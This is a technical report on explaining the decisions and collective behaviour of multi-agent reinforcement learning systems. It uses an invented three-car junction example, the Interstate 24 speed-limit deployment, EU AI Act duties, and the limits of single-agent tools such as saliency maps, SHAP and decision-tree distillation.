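# Explaining the Decisions and Collective Behaviour of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems in Safety-Critical Applications

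## What is a multi-agent reinforcement learning system, and what would it mean to explain one?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. The agents may be cars, drones, warehouse robots or units in a computer game. A designer chooses a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, rather than writing out the agents' behaviour in advance. A training algorithm then adjusts the agents to collect more of this reward. The result is usually a set of neural networks, which consist of many numerical weights and contain no record of why the agents act as they do. Explaining such a system means giving a person a true and understandable account of why the agents behaved as they did or how they would behave in other conditions.

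### One agent

With a single agent, reinforcement learning runs in a loop. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns the observation into the action. Training aims at the return, which adds up all future rewards and counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

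The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps is worth 8.1 now.

A Q-value is the expected return from taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the classic rule for learning it, which amounts to a weighted average of an old estimate and a new one:

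$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s_{\text{next}},b)\bigr)$$

After each step, the algorithm moves its old Q-value estimate a little way, set by the learning rate α, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q-value. Other algorithms train the policy directly, often using one network as the policy (the actor) and another to estimate future reward (the critic). The critic's estimate is used to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Both Q-values and the critic's estimates are forecasts of reward. If braking has a Q-value of 12 and driving on has a Q-value of 9, braking ranks higher, but the values don't explain why.

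### Three cars at a junction

This report uses an invented example from here on. Three automated cars, A, B and C, arrive at a junction without signals. At each time step, each car either goes or waits. All three receive the same reward, which is the total number of seconds they save compared with all stopping and then crossing one at a time.

The usual formal model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by its parts, which at the junction come out like this:

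- The agents are A, B and C.
- The state is everything true of the junction at one moment, including the position and speed of every vehicle. No car sees all of it.
- Each car has its own actions, go and wait. A joint action combines one from each car, so there are eight.
- The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action.
- The reward function gives one number for the whole team, which depends on the state and the joint action.
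- Each car has its own observations. A parked van may hide C from B.
- The observation function gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to.
- A horizon fixes how many steps the episode lasts, or a discount factor shrinks later rewards.

A solution is a joint policy, meaning one local policy per car. Because no car sees the full state, each does better to act on its history of observations and actions than on the latest observation alone. This makes decisions harder to explain, since car B may brake now in response to something its sensors picked up four seconds ago.

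It also makes the space of possible behaviour so large that nobody can explain a team by listing what it would do in every case. If each car has just four possible observations and five time steps, it can meet 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 different observation histories. With two actions available at each, one car has 2³⁴¹ deterministic policies to choose from, a number with 103 digits. The three cars together have 2¹⁰²³.

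Research versions of the junction are more complicated. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, trained up to three automated cars among other vehicles and pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA, and report failure rates below 0.03%. Their reward combines seven terms, including safety, comfort and yielding. A roadside unit computes throttle, brake and steering for all the cars and transmits the commands, so the cars do not decide for themselves. The vehicles in *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) are closer to A, B and C, since each chooses "Stop" or "Go" on its own.

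### Rewards, shared and separate

The junction is fully cooperative because every agent gets the same reward. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) distinguishes this from fully competitive systems, where the rewards sum to zero and one agent's gain is another's loss, and from mixed-motive systems, where the agents' interests partly conflict. Designers can also combine individual and shared terms in a reward. In *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), another study of automated cars at a junction, each car's reward has seven individual components, such as progress, delay and collision, and one traffic component shared by all the cars.

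The choice between individual and shared rewards matters for explanation. When each car has its own reward terms, the record already contains part of the explanation, such as which car lost points for delay. A single shared reward has no such breakdown. If cars A, B and C save nine seconds together, each receives a reward of nine, regardless of how much it contributed. Researchers call the problem of working out each car's contribution the credit assignment problem.

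A reward can also leave out what people care about most. A reward based on seconds saved has no term for near misses, so a team of vehicles could score well while narrowly avoiding collisions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that reward functions rarely capture every safety requirement, which is one reason to ask for explanations even when the score is high.

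### Training together, acting apart

Most MARL methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use information about the whole team. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. In the actor-critic version, a centralised critic sees the observations or actions of all three cars and guides the training of three separate actors. The critic is the only network that estimates the value of the team's joint behaviour, but developers can discard it after training, so anyone who wants to use it for explanation has to keep a copy. Amato also warns that a critic given only the true state, without the agents' histories, averages over what the agents could have known and can be badly wrong.

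Another common technique is parameter sharing, in which all the agents run the same network. They can still behave differently because their observations differ and because, as *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes, the network also receives each agent's identity as an input. If B and C share parameters but B is cautious and C is bold, comparing their weights can't explain the difference, because the weights are identical.

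Value decomposition takes yet another route. It learns a Q-value for each agent such that the separate values combine into an estimate for the team. The simplest scheme, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds them:

$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx Q_A + Q_B + Q_C$$

QMIX, a widely used successor, replaces the sum with a small "mixing" network that can combine the agents' values in any way, linear or nonlinear, as long as the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that, with the other agents' actions held fixed, the team's values rank an agent's actions in the same order as the agent's own values do. Each agent can therefore choose the action with its highest value, and the team still gets the best joint action by the network's estimate. The agents no longer need the mixing network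 after training.

An agent's Q-value can't be read as its share of the result, as the junction example shows. Suppose the paths of B and C cross. If one goes and the other waits, the team saves six seconds; if both wait, it saves none; if both go, they brake hard and lose four. When C waits, B should go, so the condition requires B's value for going to be higher than its value for waiting. When C goes, B should wait, which requires the reverse. No pair of values for B can meet both requirements. QMIX may still learn that B should go first, but some of its estimates for the other combinations must be wrong. More generally, Amato notes that the individual values in a VDN sum don't estimate any particular expected return and are learned only so that their sum fits the team's value.

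### What people ask to have explained

Requests for explanation fall into four kinds. The first is about one agent's action, such as why B waited when the road looked clear. The second is about one agent's contribution, such as how much of the nine seconds was due to C. The standard tool for measuring this is the Shapley value, an agent's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the team could be assembled. The third is about the group's behaviour, such as why the cars have started crossing in pairs when the reward has no term for pairs. The fourth comes after an incident and is about where a failure began and how it spread. Answering it often requires a structural causal model, a set of equations and noise terms that specifies how each variable is produced.

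Researchers divide the subject in similar but not identical ways. Weinberg separates attribution to individual agents from emergence, meaning effects beyond what the agents achieve individually. The survey *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence* moves from individual behaviour to interaction, then team strategy, then the performance of the whole system. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* criticises earlier work for explaining agents' actions or states but neglecting how much each agent mattered.

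An answer to one of these questions seldom answers another. A van hiding the road may explain why B waited, even if B's contribution to the result was negative. The difference is clearest in coordination failures, which Gross and colleagues define as failures that come from incompatible choices among the agents, not from any single agent's inability to act well in isolation. If B and C each wait for the other, each choice makes sense on its own, but even perfect explanations of both choices would not explain the standstill.

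### Kinds of explanation

A post hoc explanation describes an already trained policy and leaves it unchanged. A policy that is interpretable by design is readable from the start, such as a short decision tree with rules such as "if another car is within 20 metres and closer to the junction, wait". Saulières describes surrogate models, readable policies that learn to imitate an opaque one, which can be used in either way. A tree that imitates B's network is a post hoc explanation of B, and is only as good as the imitation. If the tree controls the car instead, it is the policy, so understanding the policy no longer depends on how well the tree imitates the network, though the car may drive worse.

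Explanations can also be local, covering one choice in one situation, or global, describing a policy as a whole. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) offers both for teams: diagrams that summarise what the agents do overall, and written answers to questions about when agents perform a task, why they do not, and what they do next. The distinction is not sharp. An answer to "when do agents 2 and 4 do task C?" draws on many simulated runs, yet *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), in assessing a related system, classifies only the policy summary as global and the answers to queries as local. Either kind of explanation can cover one agent or the whole team. For example, "when does B give way?" is a global question about one car, and "why did all three stop just then?" is a local question about the group.

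The distinction with the most at stake for safety is between correlational and causal explanations. Suppose the logs show that A nearly always brakes just after B does. Perhaps A is reacting to B. Perhaps both are reacting to a cyclist. The cyclist would then be a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, ask two things of a causal link that a correlation does not supply: it has a direction, and its strength excludes the influence of third variables. The average effect of B's braking is then

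$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,]$$

where Y(1) is how hard A brakes if B brakes and Y(0) is how hard A brakes if B does not, all else equal. In a simulator one can simply make B drive on, keep the cyclist in place and watch A. Zhang and colleagues estimate such effects from recorded play instead, which requires the assumption that the record includes every relevant variable. If the cyclist is missing from the logs, no adjustment can remove the cyclist's influence.

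Weinberg classes LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that score how much each input feature mattered to a network's output, as correlational. This is a little harsh, because changing one input to B's network and recomputing the output is a real intervention on the network, though not on the road. If A had really been going slower, C might have moved first, and B would have faced a different scene. Claims that a method is "causal" deserve equal suspicion. In one experiment, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits a model of how states change and scores each feature by the model's gradients. It reports that these scores vary 82% less than random ones across similar states, but random scores are easy to beat, and steady scores don't prove that the model has found the right causes.

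### The test environments

Much of the evidence on MARL explanations comes from simulated tasks, and five keep coming back. Papoudakis and colleagues describe all of them.

- Simple Spread: agents, usually three, move about a flat plane and try to cover as many landmarks as there are agents without colliding.
- Predator-prey, also called Simple Tag: slower predators have to surround a faster prey that none of them could catch alone.
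- Level-Based Foraging: agents on a grid can collect a food item only if the levels of those lifting it add up to at least the item's level.
- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC): a team of units from the game StarCraft II, each with its own agent and a limited field of view, fights an enemy team whose policies are fixed.
- The multi-robot warehouse: robots that see only the cells around them carry requested shelves to workstations, and earn a reward only for a completed delivery.

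These tasks are old by the field's standards, but researchers still rely on them. *MASTARS* (2026), for example, reports results on Simple Tag, Simple Spread and SMAC. The tasks also reward different skills. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) found that many algorithms with leading results on SMAC and a football simulation can do worse than standard methods on fully cooperative tasks. If training algorithms that do well in one simulation can do poorly in another, there is little reason to assume that an explanation method that works in SMAC will work in the warehouse, let alone at a real junction.

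## Where are such systems used, and who needs the explanations?

In March 2024, 67 agents trained with MARL began setting the speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first field deployment of its kind. The agents made 70 million decisions in their first year, according to *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* (Gigax). Most other MARL research on safety-critical tasks has been done only in simulators.

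### The speed limits on Interstate 24

Each agent controls one gantry, an overhead frame with electronic signs, and picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph every 30 seconds. All the agents run the same neural network. Each receives five numbers: the speed and density of traffic near its own gantry, the same two measurements for the next gantry upstream, and the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. The agents therefore decide in sequence, starting at the downstream end. Their reward penalises high limits in congestion and encourages both a smooth slowdown before a queue and high limits when the road is clear.

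The engineers trained eight agents on seven miles of simulated motorway, then tested the policy in simulation with 34 agents. Next they ran it on live sensor data without letting it control the signs. They gave it control only after this step.

Hand-written rules restrict the network's choices. US road-sign standards allow the speed limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next, so a filter removes any choice that would exceed this. If a queue brings one gantry down to 30, the next three gantries upstream can show at most 40, 50 and 60. A driver may therefore see a limit of 60 on a clear road because of a queue a mile and a half ahead, and the traffic at that gantry would not explain the limit.

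Other rules move the limit closer to the actual traffic speed, cap it at the legal maximum and remove a lone high limit between two lower ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's choices reach the signs unaltered up to 98% of the time, but this figure excludes gantries with a lower legal maximum. With those gantries included, the daily figure is 81.3% westbound and 87.4% eastbound. In the eastbound rush hour, it is 86.5% even with them excluded, so the rules changed about one decision in seven. An explanation based on the network alone would give the wrong reason for the limits that the rules changed.

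The engineers accepted the rule about matching traffic speed partly because it makes the limits easy to explain to motorists, even though it prevents more exotic ways of breaking up traffic waves. They left distilling the policy into a readable surrogate to future work.

The evidence that the agents give good warnings is fairly strong. On a stretch with dense camera coverage, they warned correctly of slow traffic in 88.6% of cases, against 74.4% for the older rule-based algorithm, which ran alongside without controlling the signs. The evidence that they reduce crashes is much weaker. Crashes while the signs showed reduced limits fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, but crashes at other times rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. The monthly total barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The paper's abstract gives a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which matches the gap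 between the 14% fall and the 12% rise.

Also, the "after" year began in June 2023, so the learned agents were in control for less than four months of it. US DOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) repeats the 14% figure. It also reports a 7% fall in primary crashes over a longer period, but more than one algorithm was used in that period too. These comparisons can't separate the effect of MARL from the effect of variable speed limits themselves.

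### The test with 100 cars

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium sent 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on the same motorway to smooth out stop-and-go waves. This was not a large field test of MARL, although it resembles one. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes five days of driving with several controllers, some based on mathematical models and others on AI. One of the 100 cars ran the hand-designed controller in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023).

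The learned controller came from single-agent training (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of one version. A simulated lead car replayed a real recorded drive, followed by one automated car and then 24 simulated human drivers, so the automated car had no other learning agent to adapt to. On the road, the cars received traffic information from a central server but did not communicate with each other. Jang and colleagues' article does include MARL, but in an earlier simulation of a Californian motorway, where average fuel consumption fell by 25% when a tenth of the vehicles used the learned controller.

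A group's behaviour can need explaining even when only one agent was trained. Lichtlé and colleagues simulated 200 vehicles, eight of them automated, and the traffic became smoother behind each successive automated car. None of the eight had learned to work with the others, so the combined effect came from copies of one policy reacting to traffic that the copies ahead had already smoothed.

### Other fields

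Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, open with the claim that MARL is "increasingly deployed in safety-critical domains". They mention robot fleets, transport, communication networks and power grids, but their own experiments use Simple Spread and StarCraft II. Jin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making*, call multi-agent methods "widely applicable" to driving, drones and disaster rescue, which is a claim about potential. Interstate 24 shows that deployment is possible, but one motorway is not a trend. Well-known studies in other fields are at an earlier stage:

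- Traffic signals: Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control*, tested their agents on a simulated road network modelled on Monaco's.
- Power grids: Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, trained agents to keep voltages within limits in simulated networks.
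- Air traffic: Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, had agents keep simulated aircraft apart.
- Drones: Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a swarm in simulation and then flew the policy on small physical quadrotors. This is a real test of MARL hardware control, though far from a commercial drone service.
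- Warehouses: Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, used simulated warehouses.
- Medicine: researchers have studied explanation with simulated patients, for example in a sepsis simulator where an AI agent and a clinician share the treatment decisions.

Companies may run MARL systems they have not described publicly, but based on the published evidence, "increasingly studied for safety-critical domains" would be a fairer description.

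### Who asks, and for what

Drivers, traffic operators and developers need different explanations of the same speed limit. If the limit shown on an Interstate 24 gantry drops to 40 mph while the road looks clear, a driver wants to know whether there is a good reason to slow down. An operator in the traffic management centre wants to know whether there has been a crash, and a developer wants to know whether the limit came from the network, the filter or a later rule.

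Operators already need these explanations. The agents responded to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, while reports took more than nine minutes to reach the centre's database. Some staff therefore began to treat speed limits at odd times or places as an alarm and to check nearby cameras. These operators have to tell a real queue from a faulty sensor or a knock-on effect from another gantry. Simple tools can help with this. US DOT's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) reports that even rudimentary dashboards were highly valuable for monitoring the system and supporting operating decisions.

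Developers need more detail, especially when something goes wrong. According to Shefin and colleagues, developers investigating a failure need to find out which agent deviated first, why some agents were affected before others, and how the deviation spread.

Investigators ask about responsibility after harm has occurred. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a way to measure how far an agent's policy steered towards a harmful outcome. It compares the probability of harm under the actual policy with the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could have produced:

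$$\text{intention quotient} = \frac{P_{\text{actual}} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

The denominator measures the agent's agency, or how much its choices could have changed the outcome. Suppose car B at the junction could have had anything from a 10% to a 90% chance of hitting a cyclist, depending on its policy, and its actual policy gave 20%. Its agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is 0.125, so B was close to the most careful policy available. If its agency had been near zero, the quotient would not be very informative, because B could hardly have changed the outcome. The method is for a single agent. With three cars, the best and worst that B could have done depend on what A and C do, so an investigator would first have to decide what to assume about their behaviour.

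Certifiers must decide before the system goes into use, so they need evidence about many possible situations. On Interstate 24, each new software version had to pass about a month of testing on live data and then a checklist of responses and behaviours, but neither stage required an explanation of the network.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components used to manage road traffic or supply electricity. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

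Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date for AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, as 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year of full effect.

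Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that significantly affect them, including the role the AI system played, but it explicitly excludes critical infrastructure. So even if the Nashville system were in Europe, a driver could not use Article 86 to find out why the limit was 40.

Several of the other fields are largely outside the scope of these articles. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws. The 2026 amendment does much the same for machinery, which could affect warehouse robots. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* describes.

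Articles 13, 14 and 86 treat an AI system as one unit and make no special provision for groups of interacting agents. If one company supplies a whole fleet, the fleet could perhaps count as one system with a joint output. If cars A, B and C come from three manufacturers, each manufacturer could comply separately without anyone having to explain why all three cars stopped. Elsewhere in the Act, Article 15 requires resilience to faults that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Annex IV requires technical documentation to describe interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but neither provision requires an explanation of collective behaviour.

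In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an application produces its results. It separates the needs of developers, certifiers and investigators from those of pilots and controllers during operation. A controller may have seconds to read an explanation, while an investigator may have months. The second issue covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. Its guidance on teamwork concerns people working with AI, not groups of learned agents.

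### Is testing enough?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current explanation methods are unlikely to give reliable reassurance about individual decisions. They recommend rigorous validation as a more direct route to safety, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. A plausible but false explanation could make a doctor or operator trust a bad decision.

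Formal guarantees are another alternative. A shield checks an agent's proposed action against a model of the environment and replaces it if it is unsafe. In the strictest version, Cano Córdoba treats the environment as an opponent in a game, and an action is safe only if the agent can still avoid every forbidden state whatever the environment does next. A probabilistic version limits the risk instead. Neither version requires anyone to understand the agent's network. The filter on Interstate 24 has the same advantage. If the next gantry shows 50, the filter removes 70 from the agent's options, regardless of how the network arrived at 70.

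But a guarantee covers only the properties someone has written down, and only as far as the model matches reality. The rules on Interstate 24 keep the limits orderly, yet the agents still missed 11.4% of the slowdowns in the camera test. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the averaged radar data with finer camera data and ran the same policy again. Correct warnings rose from 88.6% to 94.0%, which suggests that the input data caused about half of the misses. The test therefore also produced a useful explanation, because it identified the sensors as something to fix.

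Testers also have to choose what to test, because the 34 westbound gantries have 5³⁴ (about 6 × 10²³) possible combinations of limits before the rules remove any, and each could occur in many kinds of traffic. Running the policy on live data without letting it control the signs helps, but it can't show how drivers would react to the limits.

Explanations may support a safety case by helping testers decide where to look for faults. Shefin and colleagues point to single-agent tools that already use explanations to find unsafe behaviour and direct further tests. They argue that MARL needs something similar because a fault in one agent may first become visible in another. In their experiments, instability lasted significantly longer when they disturbed agents in states that their method had marked as influential and likely to amplify errors. This is some evidence that an explanation can identify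 good places to test, though so far only in simulated tasks.

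## Why do explanation tools made for a single agent fall short?

Researchers designed most tools for explaining reinforcement learning around a single agent. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and treats MARL as an extension of the standard setting. The tools can still be applied to a team, because each agent has its own policy to examine. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this approach for questions about one agent, such as whether its network relies on a misleading cue. They list coordination, communication and each agent's contribution as separate problems. The junction example shows why a correct answer about one car may not help explain coordination.

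### Three cars that all stop

Suppose the junction has three arms with a car on each, and every car has learned to give way to the car on its right. Car B is on car A's right, car C is on car B's right, and car A is on car C's right, so all three brake and none of them moves.

Suppose three vehicles, A, B and C, have all braked, and an engineer asks why A did. A single-agent explanation tool points to B. When the engineer deletes B from A's input, A's network switches from "wait" to "go", which confirms that A braked because of B. The same test shows that B braked because of C, and C because of A. Each explanation is correct, but together they are circular and don't explain why all three vehicles braked.

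In an ordinary episode, C's arm is empty, so B crosses and A follows two seconds later. If A's sensors cover only the road to its right, A may observe the same thing when it brakes as it did in the standstill. Any tool that uses only A's network and A's input must then give the same explanation for both episodes, although traffic flows in one and stops in the other. The standstill arises because the cars give way to each other in a loop, which is not part of any single car's decision.

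### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map over an agent's input, usually an image. A common method blurs or masks one small region at a time and measures how much the network's output changes.

Even with one agent, people have read too much into these maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about agents' behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three hypotheses of this kind on agents playing Atari games, by changing the state of the game and watching what happened to the maps:

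- In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular belief is that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall, and the maps did highlight a tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, the tunnel became more or less salient depending on where it was.
- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Tampering with the score lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, while the maps stayed much the same.
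- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed more salient when they were close. Measurements showed almost no relationship, and moving the enemies closer made almost no difference.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which then need testing by experiment. They studied only two games and one training algorithm, but their advice applies to any saliency map.

These experiments are harder when other learners are present. Atrey and colleagues warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. The bricks in Breakout don't react when someone moves them, but other agents can. If an engineer moves C to find out whether B is watching it, A also sees C in a new place and may act differently. The test isolates B's response to C's new position for only one time step. After that, B is also responding to any change in A's behaviour.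 Preventing A from reacting would avoid this, but B would then be responding to an agent that isn't behaving normally.

### Feature attribution

LIME scores features such as speeds and distances by making many small changes to an input and fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs. SHAP uses the Shapley value, with features in place of team members. It measures how much the output changes when each feature becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features could become known:

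$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(\text{features before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

Here v is the network's expected output when only the listed features are known. Suppose A's probability of braking is 0.1 with nothing known, 0.7 with only B's distance known, 0.2 with only A's own speed known, and 0.9 with both known. B's distance adds 0.6 if it is learned first and 0.7 if it is learned second, so its score is the average, 0.65. A's speed adds 0.1 if learned first and 0.2 if learned second, so its score is 0.15. The scores add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

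The result depends on how the tool fills in the unknown features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) points out that earlier uses of SHAP assumed that features are independent. When cars react to each other, their features are far from independent, so SHAP could test A's network on scenes in which B and C drive through the same spot at once.

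Beechey and colleagues instead use the situations the agent meets when it follows its policy. This is better, but in a team those situations depend on every agent's policy. If C's manufacturer updates C to yield earlier, the scores for A's braking can change even though A's network has not changed.

Attribution can also explain the wrong thing. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between an agent's behaviour, its outcome and the prediction of that outcome. In their tic-tac-toe example, every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and no feature gets any credit for it, even though the opponent's marks still affect the outcome.

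A centralised critic makes this confusion more likely because it uses information that A may not have. Attribution applied to the critic could give C's position a high score even if a van hid C from A. But attribution applied to A's policy can't give C a score if C is not in A's input, even if A is about to hit C.

Other agents also complicate explanations of uncertainty. *EXPOSURE* (2026) divides an agent's uncertainty about its return into a part due to features the agent does not see and a part due to randomness in the environment. If another agent's next move depends on something outside the first agent's full set of features, this method would count the resulting uncertainty as randomness, even if the other agent follows a fixed rule.

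The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. Beechey and colleagues say the practical limit for calculating Shapley values exactly is about a 16-square Minesweeper board, which has 65,536 subsets of features. Ten agents with 16 features each would have about 10⁴⁸. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents a faster approximation that can also keep up as an agent's behaviour changes. Faster calculation doesn't make the scores easier to interpret, however, and Beechey and colleagues caution that the scores don't reveal causal mechanisms.

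### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition requires the designer to split the reward into named parts before training. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each part, and these add up to the usual one:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows the parts of each Q-value as bars. Suppose A's Q-value is 12 for braking (10 from safety and 2 from time saved) and 9 for driving on (3 from safety and 6 from time saved). Braking scores 7 higher on safety and 4 lower on time saved, so A expects to give up time for safety.

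Reward decomposition splits the reward by type, but explaining a team's behaviour also requires knowing which agent earned it. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) applies reward decomposition to VDN, QMIX and a related algorithm. Three agents set the data rates for three users of virtual reality and similar services on a simulated 5G network. The reward has separate parts for delay, packet delivery and data rate, and for each part the whole team receives the lowest score among the three users. If the second user's connection is slow, all three agents get a poor delay score, so the breakdown shows that delay was the problem but not which user experienced it.

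The method was still useful for designing the reward. In the simulations, the packet delivery part of the reward contributed most to good performance. However, this finding does not show what each agent did.

Splitting the reward can also lead an agent to rank actions differently from the team, which ordinary QMIX prevents. In the basic decomposed version of QMIX, each part of the reward has its own mixing network, but each agent adds up its own values and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose one action is worth 2 for delay and 0 for delivery, and another is worth 0 for delay and 1 for delivery. The agent picks the first, but if the mixing networks count its delivery value three times as much as its delay value, the second is better for the team. Iturria-Rivera and colleagues also propose an adaptive version that uses the networks' gradients when choosing actions, which may reduce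 this problem.

### Decision trees

VIPER, a popular single-agent method, turns a neural network into a decision tree. It lets a tree control the agent and records what the original network would have done in each situation. It then trains a new tree on these records, giving more weight to situations where a bad action would do more harm. It repeats this for several rounds and keeps the best tree.

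In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied this method to each agent in a team separately. While one agent's tree learns, the other agents keep their original networks and are treated as part of the environment. Each tree therefore learns to work with the original networks, which are later replaced by trees as well.

In one test, two defenders had to split up and cover two targets against an adversary that did not know which target was real. The trees for both defenders mostly used the position of the real target. Defenders that act this way are unlikely to cover both targets, and they also make the real one easier for the adversary to identify.

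Testing one tree at a time can miss this problem because the other defender still uses its original network. Milani and colleagues therefore also tested the whole team using trees. Trees trained separately did worse than trees trained together. Separate training is still reasonable if only one agent needs to be readable or if the agents don't need to coordinate.

### Summaries of important moments

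A policy summary is a short selection of clips that shows how an agent behaves. HIGHLIGHTS, a well-known method that *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes, selects moments when the choice of action matters most:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If A's Q-value is 12 for braking and −30 for driving on, the moment scores 42 and is likely to be in the summary. During the standstill, waiting might be worth 5.0 and going 4.9, because A expects the others to move soon. Each second would then score only 0.1, so the summary could leave out the standstill. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines such clips with a breakdown of the reward, but this would not restore the standstill to the summary, because the Q-values still belong to one agent.

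One remedy is to compare joint actions instead, but their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. The three cars have only eight joint actions, while ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. At a thousand evaluations per second, checking them all would take about 2.7 hours for a single time step. Over two time steps, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of joint actions.

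Changing one agent's action at a time takes only 40 checks, and changing every pair adds 720. These shortcuts miss any problem that appears only when three or more agents change together. QMIX can find its highest and lowest joint values without a search, but some of its estimates may be wrong, as with the crossing paths of B and C.

### Agents that change during training

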